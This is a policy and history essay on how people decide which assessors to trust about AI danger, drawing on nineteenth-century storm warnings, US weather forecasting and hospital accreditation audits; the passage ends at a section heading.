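# Who Is Trusted to Declare an AI System Dangerous: Public Safety Institutes, Commercial Evaluators and Their Disagreements

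## What it takes to be believed about a danger

Governments, companies and nonprofits test advanced AI models and publish judgments on how capable and dangerous they are. These judgments sometimes conflict. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as American models that were eight months old, but by the developer's own figures, it matched models only two months old.

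Few people who read those two figures can rerun the tests. A minister, or a company choosing a model, has to decide which assessor to believe, mostly from evidence about the assessors themselves. People have faced the same choice over storm warnings since the 1860s and over hospital inspections since the 1960s, long enough to see how some of those choices turned out.

### Being right, being believed, being obeyed

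An assessor has epistemic authority when people accept its factual claims without being able to check them. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied how scientists gained this authority. He argued that no fixed set of features separates science from everything else. Scientists draw the line in public argument, describing science in whatever way works best against their current rival. The winners get jobs, research money and some protection from political interference.

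One of Gieryn's cases is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, whose rivals included the clergy. In 1871 Britons prayed publicly for the Prince of Wales, who had typhoid, and when he recovered, clergymen credited the prayers. The next year an article proposed having the nation pray for one hospital and comparing its death rates before and after. Tyndall encouraged the experiment, but nobody ran it.

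Gieryn later called this kind of dispute a credibility contest, in which rivals compete in public for the standing to say what is true. In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, he argues that these contests are decided in courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms rather than in the laboratory. Erikainen and Stewart (2020), in *Credibility Contests*, applied the idea to news coverage of home-made masks and sanitiser early in the Covid-19 pandemic. In their account, all sides usually appeal to science, even while they disagree about what science is and which truths it contains. *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science* describes the same contests in regulation, where scientists, officials and interest groups compete over who gets to interpret the research behind a rule.

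Gieryn's account explains who wins, but not who is right. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman distinguishes objective experts from reputational ones. An objective expert holds a substantial body of true beliefs about a field and can use it to answer new questions, while a reputational expert is someone whom many people believe to be an objective expert. A person can be one without being the other, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) likewise allows authority and expertise to exist separately.

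Being believed is separate from having the power to make others act. A regulator that can legally block a sale can do so whether or not the public trusts its science, and even a warning that everybody believes may change nothing if nobody has the power to stop the danger.

### Where the standing comes from

Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other, and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* turns much the same list into questions for policy makers. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman and Goldman's successors, doubts that outsiders can reliably reach a better-justified view this way. When institutions judge dangers, outsiders have to rely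 mostly on each institution's legal mandate, track record, access to evidence, and independence.

A mandate gives an assessor its position before it has shown any skill. *Some problems with particularism* even defines epistemic authority by credentials and positions, and holds that people with this authority are reliable only if the system gives posts to reliable people. Sometimes the post itself makes its holder reliable, as when an intelligence analyst judges well because the job gives access to files that others cannot see. CAISI has a mandate from the government. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said in 2025 that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. A sceptic can cite this mandate as a reason to doubt CAISI, since NIST also describes CAISI as part of its effort to advance American leadership in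 AI.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise a layperson can get. For example, only a specialist can now assess the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check it. If somebody keeps making statements like that and they keep coming true, a layperson can infer real expertise without learning any astronomy. For assessors who give probabilities, a layperson can check calibration over many forecasts, since a single outcome proves very little. Rain, for instance, should have fallen on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 30% chance of it.

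Evaluators with more access to an AI system tend to be less independent of its developer. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) discussed this tradeoff in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). Developers assessing their own systems have the relevant material, and internal evaluation was then the more mature practice. But people who evaluate themselves may also be more forgiving, and NTIA called independence crucial to public trust in the results.

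Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to fund work on drugs that already looked good, so the gap does not show that payment biased anyone's judgment, but someone who has only a company's report faces much the same practical problem either way.

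An assessor also needs independence from the government of the day, and a lack of it can be very hard to detect. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished a forecast's consistency, meaning how well it matches what the forecaster really thinks, from its accuracy and its usefulness. Brooks and Doswell (1996) pointed out that consistency is entirely under the forecaster's control and that others can hardly verify it. Similarly, if a state body softened its verdict to suit a minister, readers could not tell from the published document.

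Agreement among assessors is weaker evidence than it seems unless they worked at least partly independently. Goldman shows this with probability theory. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a tester flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. One flag raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 31%. A second flag from an equally good, independent tester raises it to 64%. If the second tester simply repeats the first one's verdict, the chance stays at 31%, however many others repeat it. Testers who run the same public questions with the same settings fall somewhere between these two cases.

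### The assessors and their vocabulary

State institutes, such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), are government bodies that test AI models. AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commercial evaluators test, rate or certify AI systems for profit. Nonprofit evaluators, such as the research group METR, are also private but have no owners to pay. None of these forms guarantees independence, because a state institute answers to a government, a commercial evaluator may sell to the companies it judges, and a nonprofit needs donors.

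Certification and accreditation are often confused. The International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification?* (2021) repeats the international definition of certification as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". A third party is independent of both the provider and the user. Accreditation is usually one level higher. In the matching definition, given by Quality Magazine, an accreditor attests that a body is competent to do the assessing. For example, a laboratory certifies a kettle, and an accreditor vouches for the laboratory. In American hospitals, though, accreditation means approval of the hospital itself. Under a rule known as deemed status, a private accreditor's approval can serve as proof that the hospital meets government requirements. The International Organization for Standardization added "impartiality" and "independence" to its defined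 terms only in the second edition of its vocabulary, ISO (2020).

### What an AI evaluation can establish

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a practice computer network. A safeguard test measures how well the refusals and filters around the model hold up when a determined user tries to get past them. In pre-deployment testing, assessors run these tests before the developer releases the model, so an outsider needs either the developer's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

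A model may score well on a test because it memorized the questions from its training data, so some testers use held-out benchmarks, whose questions stay private. Scores also depend on elicitation, which is the effort, tools and computing power that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. CAISI notes that its results on SWE-Bench Verified, a common test of software repair, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the instructions, the supporting software and the amount of text it lets the model process. A low score can therefore reflect poor elicitation rather than a weak model, which means an inadequate test can make a dangerous model look safe.

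Testers can measure a system's capabilities correctly and still not know how it will behave in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that a system's ability to complete a task is weak evidence of when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. Tests may also leave out the tools, users and permissions that affect what happens outside the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that some faults may appear only in real use, so pre-deployment tests would miss them.

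A weather forecaster learns within a day whether a forecast was right, but a tester who warns that a model could help an amateur build a weapon may never learn whether the warning was. If the developer adds safeguards and no attack follows, perhaps the warning prevented one, or perhaps nobody was ever going to try. The public record looks the same in both cases. Reassurance is also hard to check, because if testers miss a dangerous ability, their verdict looks sound for as long as nobody uses it. Rival testers can rerun a capability test and compare scores, but they mostly can't check the step from capability to danger, which is the step governments care about.

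### False alarms, misses and the price of protection

Even where outcomes are plain, scoring an assessor takes care. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, sets them out like this:

| | Tornado came | No tornado came |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

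Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never looked at a weather map and never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. The percentage combines two kinds of error, 72 false alarms and 23 missed tornadoes. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed subtracting the share of cases without a tornado in which Finley forecast one (72 of 2,752) from the share of tornado cases he predicted correctly (28 of 51), which gives 0.52. Gilbert's measure, which discounts hits expected by chance, gives 0.22.

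Which error is worse depends on what protection costs. Let C be the cost of protecting oneself and L the loss that protection avoids. Protection costs C whether or not the harm arrives; going without costs L with probability p, or pL on average. So it pays to protect when pL exceeds C, that is, when

p > C/L.

If C = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 5%. Two assessors who put the probability of danger at 3% and 12% would then give opposite advice. If their estimates were 12% and 40%, they would be much further apart on the probability but give the same advice, so their disagreement need not delay the decision.

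The rule also shows what Finley's forecasts were worth. Somebody who took shelter on each of the 100 warnings would have paid 100C and still suffered the 23 missed tornadoes. Following the warnings would have been cheaper than always sheltering or never sheltering for anyone whose C/L was between roughly 0.9% and 28%. The warnings were useless to people outside that range. *Predictability and economic value*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, concludes that no single score can serve users with different costs.

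The same holds for AI, but the losses from delay and from harm may fall on different people. Suppose everyone agrees that there is a 12% chance of serious harm if a developer releases a model now. A government that counts the harm as a loss of 20 and a delay as a loss of 1 has a threshold of 5%, so it should want the delay. A developer that would lose 5 by waiting and bear only 10 of the harm itself has a threshold of 50%, so it should want to release. They disagree about whose losses count and for how much, so further testing won't bring them to agree unless it changes the probability a lot. Some disputes about danger are of this kind, even when both sides argue about test scores.

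The rule is weak when the loss would be ruinous. Course notes from the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* warn that a small chance of catastrophe may fall below the threshold and still bankrupt the person who ignored it. The rule works on averages over many decisions, and someone ruined by one loss cannot go on to make the others. Assigning a larger value to L partly answers this objection but makes the assessor's job harder. If L is 1,000 times C, the threshold drops to 0.1%. An assessor would need about 3,000 comparable cases without any harm to show with the usual 95% confidence that harm is rarer than that, whereas CAISI's comparison of May 2026 drew on 35 models.

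## Storm warnings become a government task, and private forecasters win a place, 1861 to 1991

AI testers have issued few warnings that have been checked against what happened, but Britain's first storm forecasters soon had hundreds. Colonel William Sykes, the MP for Aberdeen, told the House of Commons in 1867 that the government had issued 414 storm warnings over three years and that storms had followed 75% of them. Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, gives the yearly figures as 81%, 68% and 75%. The warnings had stopped by the time Sykes spoke, because the scientists who had just taken over the weather service thought the rules behind them were not scientific enough. Within about a year, sailors, ports and MPs had forced the scientists to resume the warnings.

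### FitzRoy's cones and drums

Robert FitzRoy, who had commanded the Beagle on Charles Darwin's voyage, ran the Meteorological Department of the Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce and shipping. The department collected weather statistics from ships. On the night of 26 October 1859, a storm wrecked the Royal Charter, a modern iron ship with auxiliary engines, on the coast of Anglesey, and almost everyone aboard died. FitzRoy investigated the wreck and concluded that a warning system could have prevented it (Burton, 1989, *The history of the British Meteorological Office to 1905*). The British Association, a leading scientific society with Prince Albert as its president, was already pressing for such a system, and the Board of Trade agreed to one in June 1860.

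Telegraph clerks at thirteen coastal stations read the instruments and wired the results to London, and Paris sent observations from the continent. FitzRoy assumed that weather moves roughly from west to east, so a storm at one place should later reach places further east. He pictured a warm, moist current of air from the south-west and a cold, dry one from the north-east, with storms as eddies between them. He considered changes in pressure, wind and temperature together, without first drawing a map, and sent out his forecast within an hour of receiving the observations.

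When FitzRoy expected a gale, he telegraphed the stations at risk, and they hoisted a signal on a mast. A cone meant a gale from the north or the south, depending on which way it pointed. A drum meant gales from several directions in turn, and a drum with a cone meant a heavy gale. The shapes looked the same from every side, and coastguards repeated them along the shore. Coastal stations used such signals until 1984, according to the Royal Meteorological Society's *History Group Newsletter* (2015).

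FitzRoy issued his first warnings on 6 February 1861. He later said that a fleet at Shields, at the mouth of the Tyne, had ignored them and lost many ships. But Guinness World Records' *First regular weather forecast* reports that the telegram went to Aberdeen, Hull, Yarmouth and Dover. It places the worst damage between Newcastle and Whitby, a stretch of coast that includes Shields and that the system did not yet cover. The sailors there may have disbelieved the warning or never received it.

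In August 1861 FitzRoy went beyond his instructions and began sending daily weather forecasts to newspapers. He chose the word "forecast" to distinguish them from prophecies. The forecasts brought him more critics, some of whom had money at stake. In 1863 the meteorologist James Glaisher and several partners tried to launch a company that would sell a daily paper of weather maps, and FitzRoy thought they resented his giving information away. Shipowners lost income when captains stayed in port. Augustus Smith, an MP who attacked the department's spending, held the lease of the Isles of Scilly, and FitzRoy hinted in *The Times* that Smith regretted losing the harbour dues from ships in distress.

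Burton found that the seafarers who used the warnings overwhelmingly valued them. The cost-loss rule helps explain why. A fisherman who stayed ashore gave up a day or two's catch, but one who sailed into a gale could lose the boat and his life, so a warning could be worth obeying even if it was wrong half the time. An owner who didn't sail risked only money and could reasonably want a higher standard of proof.

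### How Galton's committee counted gales

FitzRoy took his own life in April 1865. The Board of Trade then consulted the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and set up a committee of three to examine the department. Francis Galton, later famous for his work on statistics, chaired it. The other members were Thomas Farrer of the Board of Trade and Frederick Evans of the Admiralty.

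This committee wanted to end the daily newspaper forecasts but keep the storm warnings, according to passages of its report that a minister read to the Commons in 1867. It called the warnings too important and too popular "to be allowed to die", and wanted the department to write down its rules and test them. It also said that if money was short, ministers should postpone prediction and pay first for better observations. These passages contradict the common claim that the committee was to blame for ending the warnings. They also contradict the Met Office's page about FitzRoy, which says the committee concluded that all forecasting should stop.

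The committee complained mainly that nobody could say what the rules were. Thomas Babington, FitzRoy's deputy, had told its members that the method could not be stated as rules or laws.

Its scoring was harsh. Coastal observers recorded the wind for 72 hours after each warning. Suppose FitzRoy warned a stretch of coast with nine observers, and one of them recorded a gale. Galton counted nine warnings, of which one was right, for a score of 11%. A modern forecaster would treat the stretch as one sea area and count one correct warning. Burton rescored two samples in the modern way:

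| Sample | Galton's count, by station | Burton's count, by sea area |
|---|---|---|
| Three days in 1863 | 84 of 193 correct (44%) | 28 of 37 correct (76%) |
| December 1863 | 236 of 387 correct (61%) | 68 of 76 correct (90%) |

The observers also stood on land, where the wind is usually weaker than at sea. But Burton concedes that 72 hours is a long time, so some warnings probably got credit for the wrong gale. Neither count includes gales that came without a warning, or shows how often a gale would have struck within three days of a random moment in December. Even 90% is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it looks. Gilbert found the same weakness in Finley's tornado scores twenty years later.

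Galton made his own mistake about probability. He listed the maxims he thought the forecasters used and supposed that a forecast relied on three of them, each right 80% of the time. He multiplied the three probabilities, got 0.512, and concluded that such a forecast was little better than a coin toss. That works if the maxims are independent and the forecast fails whenever one of them does. But a falling barometer and a shifting wind may both be signs of the same storm. If so, seeing both makes the storm more likely than seeing one, just as danger is more likely when a second independent tester also flags it.

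The scientists did have reason to worry about the data. FitzRoy had never had the telegraph stations inspected. Robert Scott, who took charge of the weather office in 1867, inspected them and found dusty thermometers, some hanging under the roofs of railway stations, and clerks who were guessing the force of the wind.

### Thirteen months without warnings

The decisive refusal came from the Royal Society in October 1866. Its council agreed that a scientific committee should take over the department's research but rejected Galton's proposal that the committee also issue storm warnings. The council wrote that the warnings relied on "rules mainly empirical" and that a scientific body might take them on once they had become more strictly scientific. Until then, it said, the government could arrange them itself if it wanted them.

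Sixteen months earlier the council had recommended that Babington continue the warnings at the Board of Trade, so it objected only to issuing them itself. Sykes accused the scientists of putting their dignity ahead of the public's interests. An assessor with a high reputation has more to lose from a visible mistake than from keeping quiet, which may be one reason the body most likely to be believed declined to issue warnings.

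Nobody else took on the storm warnings. The Treasury wanted a very strong case before it would pay, and the Board of Trade gave eight days' notice that the warnings would end on 7 December 1866. Babington resigned that day. Burton suspects he resigned in protest but found no document to prove it. Eight scientists chosen by the Royal Society took over the department's work with £10,000 a year. By Sykes's figures, FitzRoy's whole department had cost about £4,300.

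Four days after the warnings ended, Joseph Baxendell, a secretary of the Manchester Literary and Philosophical Society, attacked the decision at one of its meetings. He pointed out that people already relied on many rules that had no full theory behind them, such as those for the strength of metals and the correction of compasses in iron ships. The Manchester Chamber of Commerce and the town council of Leith also protested, and Parliament received 28 petitions with 1,744 signatures. The new committee offered to telegraph weather reports to ports that would pay half the cost. Sykes called this a mockery because fishermen needed forecasts and would be paying for reports of the previous day's weather.

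Stephen Cave, the minister who answered Sykes, asked "Who shall decide when doctors disagree?" and deferred to the Royal Society. He also reminded MPs that they had mocked the warnings while FitzRoy was alive and discovered their merits only after the warnings had stopped. Thomas Milner Gibson, who had run the Board of Trade when it set up the Galton inquiry, made a better argument. He said that FitzRoy had prophesied successfully, but nobody had established that another person could use the same system. A public service can't depend on one man's gift. There is some evidence that this one didn't, because Babington was doing most of the forecasting by late 1864, and the score for the year to spring 1865 was 75%, the same as the three-year average.

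Money eventually settled the argument. A large deputation went to see the Duke of Richmond, president of the Board of Trade, on 31 May 1867. The scientists then learned that they would lose their grant unless they did something about storms. They still held out for a time. Hansard records Cave telling the Commons on 24 June that they felt obliged to decline "at present". Eventually they agreed to report storms that had already struck somewhere on the coast. A port that received a report raised FitzRoy's drum. A sailor who saw it had to walk to the telegraph office, read where the storm was, and work out for himself whether it was coming his way. The Royal Meteorological Society dates the first of these signals to 10 January 1868.

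Proper storm warnings resumed in March 1874, after an international congress in Vienna had discussed the question, and public forecasts resumed in 1879. In 1887 Scott acknowledged that the principles in use were still mainly FitzRoy's. The office was warning ships without the theory that the Royal Society had wanted to wait for, which still did not exist. Burton looked at deaths in British coastal waters during the 1867 gap in warnings and thought they did nothing to clear the committee of blame. He also cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from so few years, so nobody knows how many deaths the suspension caused, if any.

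Much of AI testing also consists of "rules mainly empirical". Testers can measure what a model does without a theory that explains it, so the Royal Society's objection would apply to them too. The sailors' support was evidence that storm warnings worked, because they could see for themselves whether a gale followed the drum signal. The public can rarely check an AI tester's warning that way, so testers can less easily cite public support in their defence.

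### The Weather Bureau and the "fake forecasters"

In the United States, the army's Signal Corps began issuing forecasts in 1871, and Congress transferred the work to a civilian Weather Bureau in 1890. The Bureau competed with almanacs and "weather prophets" that sold predictions for the coming month, season or year, some based on the planets or on sunspots. In *A Tornado is Coming!*, the historian Jamie Pietruska describes the Bureau's effort to become the only forecaster that people trusted. An act of 1894 helped by making it a crime to counterfeit a weather forecast, punishable by a $500 fine or ninety days in prison, but it did not stop anyone from selling their own forecasts, however wild.

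The Bureau used publicity against those rivals. Willis Moore, its chief from 1895 to 1913, had staff investigate dozens of them, and in July 1904 the *Monthly Weather Review* printed a list of "fake forecasters". One was Alton Elmer, whose Weather Forecast Company supplied a newspaper in St Paul, Minnesota. Pietruska (2018) shows that the label fitted Elmer badly. He worked from the Bureau's own morning weather map. His company's main selling point was a three-day forecast, when the Bureau did not regularly forecast more than two days ahead, though the company also sold monthly forecasts.

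Cleveland Abbe, the government's chief meteorologist, apologised and called Elmer an honest forecaster whom the market had tempted into longer-range predictions. The *Review* printed a letter from Elmer beneath the apology, in which he dismissed long-range forecasting as "humbuggery". He said he had gone into business only because he was too old to join the Bureau, and that newspaper editors kept demanding sensational predictions.

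This is the boundary-drawing that Gieryn described, carried out by officials who had a journal and a legal department. The Bureau was right that farmers could not use the planets to predict rain in August. But it treated any forecast beyond its own two-day range as suspect, and so its list of frauds also included a competitor with methods similar to its own. Its officials complained that the public praised the long-range forecasters for every success and remembered every government mistake. If they were right, people were judging forecasters by their results but doing it badly, and a list of names did not help them do it better.

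### Galveston and the Cuban forecasters

In Cuba, under American occupation after the war of 1898, the Bureau's rivals were established scientists. The Jesuit observatory at Belén College in Havana had made daily observations since 1859. Newspapers had praised the hurricane forecasts of Benito Viñes, its director until 1893, and the Bureau published his study of hurricanes in 1898. Pietruska's *Hurricanes, Crops, and Capital* (2016) argues that American officials looked down on the region's people while depending on Cuban expertise.

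In the summer of 1900 the Bureau persuaded the War Department, which governed Cuba, to keep Cuban forecasters' storm messages off the government telegraph lines. Early in September a storm crossed Cuba. Forecasters in Washington expected it to turn north-east over Florida and run up the Atlantic coast. Cuban forecasters thought it would continue into the Gulf of Mexico towards Texas. On 8 September the storm struck Galveston as a hurricane and killed between 8,000 and 12,000 people. Moore and Isaac Cline, the Bureau's official in Galveston, later disagreed about whether and when the Bureau had formally issued a hurricane warning.

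The restriction made it harder for anyone to learn that competent forecasters disagreed about the storm's track. Knowing this would have helped people in Galveston even if they couldn't tell which forecast was right, because a modest chance of a direct hit was enough to justify moving to higher ground or leaving the island. A Cuban telegram might not have saved the city, since somebody in Texas would have had to receive it in time and believe it over the Bureau's forecast, and people would have had to leave.

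### The word "tornado"

The government suppressed its own tornado forecasts. The Signal Corps stopped predicting tornadoes in 1887, soon after Finley's experiment, because its leaders believed the panic would do more harm than the storms. The Weather Bureau kept the ban until 1938 and discouraged the word "tornado" for years afterwards. Its forecasters wrote of "severe local storms" instead.

The fear had some basis. Most of Finley's tornado forecasts had been false alarms, and each covered a large area where most people would have been safe anyway. But the ban applied a single judgment about the burden of taking shelter to everyone, from a family with a storm cellar to a factory that would lose a day's production.

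The military ended the silence on tornado forecasts in March 1948. On 20 March a tornado hit Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma and wrecked many aircraft. Two weather officers there, Ernest Fawbush and Robert Miller, studied the conditions that came before such storms. On 25 March they saw a similar pattern and forecast a tornado for the base. Crews secured what they could before a tornado struck that evening.

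The National Research Council's *Fair Weather* (2003), a study of public and private weather services, lists this as the first successful forecast of a tornado. Some of Finley's forecasts had also come true, but they covered whole districts, whereas Fawbush and Miller named a single base. A single success like this also owes a lot to luck. More important, the Air Force had its own forecasters and its own property to protect, and it did not have to keep a general public calm. Word of its forecasts spread, and people asked why civilians could not have them. In 1950 the Bureau's chief told its offices not to suggest that the Bureau was unwilling or unable to forecast tornadoes, and in 1952 the Bureau began issuing tornado forecasts to the public.

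### Meteorologists go into business

Before the Second World War, nearly all the important private meteorologists in the United States worked for airlines. After the war, many returning Air Force and Navy forecasters wanted to make a living from what they had learned. The first group of private weather companies opened in 1946. The National Research Council dates the first private forecast by a meteorologist for a client to 1935. Elmer was selling forecasts in St Paul three decades earlier, so the council evidently did not count him as a meteorologist.

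Irving Krick was the best-known of the new businessmen. He had headed the meteorology department at the California Institute of Technology and helped to forecast the weather for the D-Day landings. He claimed much of the credit for that forecast, but others who had worked on it objected that his team had favoured 5 June, the day Eisenhower abandoned because of bad weather. Krick also sold forecasts for weeks and months ahead, made by matching current weather patterns to past ones. Most meteorologists saw no evidence that these worked, but clients kept buying them. The Bureau couldn't dismiss a former professor as an amateur, as it had the weather prophets, and a customer who went by credentials would have chosen Krick.

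In 1957 the American Meteorological Society (AMS), the profession's main body, began certifying consulting meteorologists who satisfied it about their knowledge, experience and character. Anyone could still sell forecasts without certification, but certified consultants had been vouched for by other meteorologists, which helped customers screen out the untrained. Certification did not include scoring a consultant's forecasts, so customers who wanted to know how often they came true had to keep their own records.

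The Bureau had meanwhile begun to leave some work to private meteorologists. In a circular letter of 9 March 1948, it told its offices not to give the impression that they had "exclusive rights" in meteorology. The letter said that a request probably belonged to a private meteorologist if it resembled work that an engineer or lawyer would do for a private client. Pielke (2003), in *Public-Private Provision of Weather and Climate Services*, notes that the letter went out two weeks before an AMS conference on the same subject, and suggests that the Bureau wanted to act first.

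The conference produced a six-point program, which the chief of the Bureau, the consultants and the AMS agreed to. The Bureau would recognise and encourage industrial meteorology as a legitimate field. It would tell the organisations it served that its service was not tailored to them, give them a list of consulting firms, and pass on requests for specialised work. Its staff would look out for businesses that might benefit from hiring a consultant. It would accept outside money for research only when private consultants could not do the work. The Bureau never adopted the program as formal policy.

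Five years later the Department of Commerce appointed the Advisory Committee on Weather Services to look at the question again, and the committee reported in *Weather Is the Nation's Business* (1953). It found several field offices still competing directly with private forecasters. It wanted the Bureau to replace its circular with the six points, and to let private meteorologists make radio and television programmes without censorship. Six of the committee's eight members worked in the private sector, as Pielke points out, so its enthusiasm for private forecasting was unsurprising. The government carried out most of the committee's recommendations, and the industry grew quickly, but the department did not set up the complaints body the committee had proposed.

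### Public data, private products

The Bureau became the National Weather Service in 1970. In a 1978 policy, it promised to supply its products to private firms without favouring any of them, and not to provide specialised services to business where a commercial firm offered or could offer them. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration proposed selling the government's weather satellites, and in 1984 Congress prohibited the sale. The argument over the satellites prompted the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the Weather Service's parent agency, to write a new policy on how government and private forecasters should divide the work. It published a draft in 1989, took comments, and issued the final policy in January 1991.

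Under that policy the Weather Service collects observations, runs the large forecasting models, and issues warnings and general forecasts to everyone. Private firms make products for particular customers, such as an hourly forecast for a power plant or a snow forecast for a ski resort. Broadcasters and newspapers pass the official warnings on to the public. Government forecasters go on air mainly in emergencies or to teach people how to prepare.

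The economics support this division. The National Academies Press' *Legal, Social, Policy, and Economic Framework* explains that observations are expensive to gather but cost almost nothing to copy, and that one person's use of them doesn't reduce what is available to others. The Weather Service budgeted $88 million for collecting data in 2003. A private company that tried to recover that much by selling warnings would exclude everyone who didn't pay, including some people in the storm's path. A forecast made for one power plant is different because the seller can withhold it from others and several firms can compete to provide it.

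The law also treats government and private forecasters differently. Courts usually find the government immune when someone sues over a bad forecast, so people harmed by one usually have no legal remedy. Private forecasters have no such protection and can owe their customers damages if they were careless or dishonest, so they limit their liability by contract and buy insurance.

Every American weather forecaster, public or private, can start from the same government observations, and outsiders can compare their forecasts with the same weather. AI testing has no such shared basis. To copy this arrangement, a government would first have to obtain access to developers' models and then find a way to share that access, which is much harder than sharing barometer readings.

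Even with shared data, the 1991 policy was seriously ambiguous. It stated that the Weather Service "will not compete with the private sector" where a firm provided or could provide a service, unless the law directed otherwise. Some companies thought this barred the government from giving the public any information that a company could supply. According to the National Research Council, the Weather Service thought it barred only customised products for individual clients. The law supported the Weather Service's interpretation, because the act of 1890 requires the government to forecast the weather and issue storm warnings, and an agency's policy cannot override a statute. But the act also requires it to serve agriculture, commerce and navigation, and Pielke traces the recurring quarrels to this double mission. The policy included no procedure for settling disputes and no penalty for violations.

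## Private accreditors and the inspectors who re-check them, 1965 to 2026

In American hospital inspection, by contrast, the government has measured disagreements between public and private assessors since the 1970s. Private accreditors inspect most hospitals, government inspectors re-inspect a sample, and officials tell Congress how often the private teams missed something serious. In the year to September 2019, the private teams missed something serious at 42 of the 99 hospitals sampled.

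### Deemed status

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays only hospitals that meet its health and safety rules, called conditions of participation. To show that it meets them, a hospital can let its state government inspect it. The state does this under contract to the federal agency that runs Medicare, now the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). The hospital can instead pay a private accreditor, whose approval CMS accepts as proof. This approval gives the hospital deemed status, which 82% of Medicare hospitals had in 2021.

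When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it wrote the authority of one accreditor, the Joint Commission, into the law. Medical and hospital associations had founded this nonprofit in 1951. Other accreditors later had to apply to the agency that ran Medicare, which could reject them. It could not reject the Joint Commission, whose authority only Congress could revoke. In 1972 Congress told the agency to check the Joint Commission's inspections and report the results every year, but the agency had no power to dismiss the Joint Commission until 2008.

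The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, took up this problem in *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004). In 2008 Congress passed a law that, according to GAO, gave CMS the same authority over the Joint Commission as over every other accreditor. That September CMS approved a new competitor, DNV, and in 2013 it approved another. Competition has not changed the market much. In 2021 the Joint Commission still accredited 2,922 of the 3,509 hospitals with deemed status.

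If an accreditor withdraws its approval, the hospital loses deemed status and has to satisfy state inspectors, but only CMS can end its Medicare payments. Accreditors rarely deny or withdraw approval. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) lists 21 denials in 1,186 hospital inspections by accreditors in fiscal 2021. The Joint Commission denied 4 hospitals in 913 inspections and DNV denied 13 in 167. DNV was not necessarily stricter, because an accreditor must reject a new applicant that has a serious deficiency, and new applicants made up a quarter of DNV's inspections but only 4% of the Joint Commission's. CMS also found accreditors recording serious deficiencies as minor ones, which may have reduced the number of denials.

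The two verdicts could publicly contradict each other. CMS (2026) reports that some facilities kept their accreditation after Medicare expelled them for breaking its rules.

### How the state re-checks an inspection

CMS chose a sample of hospitals for these re-checks, called validation surveys, from the schedules that accreditors sent it every month. The accreditor inspected each hospital as usual. Within 60 days after that visit ended, state inspectors carried out their own full inspection without knowing what the accreditor had found.

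CMS then compared the two lists. It started with the state's "condition-level" deficiencies, meaning failures bad enough to limit a hospital's ability to give adequate care or to endanger patients. For each one, it looked for a comparable entry of any severity on the accreditor's list. If there was none, and the problem had probably existed at the time of the first visit, CMS counted it as missed. One miss was enough to count against the accreditor for the whole inspection:

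disparity rate = inspections in which the accreditor missed at least one serious deficiency ÷ all inspections in the sample.

In fiscal 2019 the sample contained 99 hospitals. State inspectors found serious deficiencies at 48 of them, and the accreditor had missed at least one at 42, so the rate was 42 ÷ 99, or 42%. These are the most recent figures for hospitals, excluding psychiatric hospitals:

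| Fiscal year | Hospitals in sample | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 107 | not given | not given | 47% |
| 2019 | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% |
| 2020 (to 4 March) | 40 | 19 | 18 | 45% |
| 2021 | 0 | – | – | – |

The 2018 rate is calculated from CMS's statement that it fell by five percentage points the next year. The pandemic stopped the re-inspections in March 2020, and in its August 2025 report, CMS described them as the last of the traditional kind.

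The disparity rate depends on both how many providers have serious problems and how well accreditors find them. Home health agencies had a rate of only 8% in 2019, but state inspectors found serious deficiencies at just 8 of the 84 agencies they visited, and accreditors had missed at least one at 7 of those 8. That is the same proportion as for hospitals, 42 of 48. The official rates alone would suggest that accreditors were five times better at inspecting home health agencies. Finley's 96.6% was misleading for a similar reason.

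The rate also counts only what accreditors missed. If an accreditor found a serious deficiency that state inspectors overlooked, the score did not change, and a careless state team made the accreditor look better. CMS was therefore assuming that the state was right and measuring how far accreditors fell short of it. The law rests on the same assumption about each hospital. When state inspectors found a serious deficiency, CMS removed the hospital's deemed status and put it under state supervision until it complied. This left little room to dispute whose findings to believe about a particular hospital, so the argument was about the accreditors' general performance.

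### The accreditors' reply

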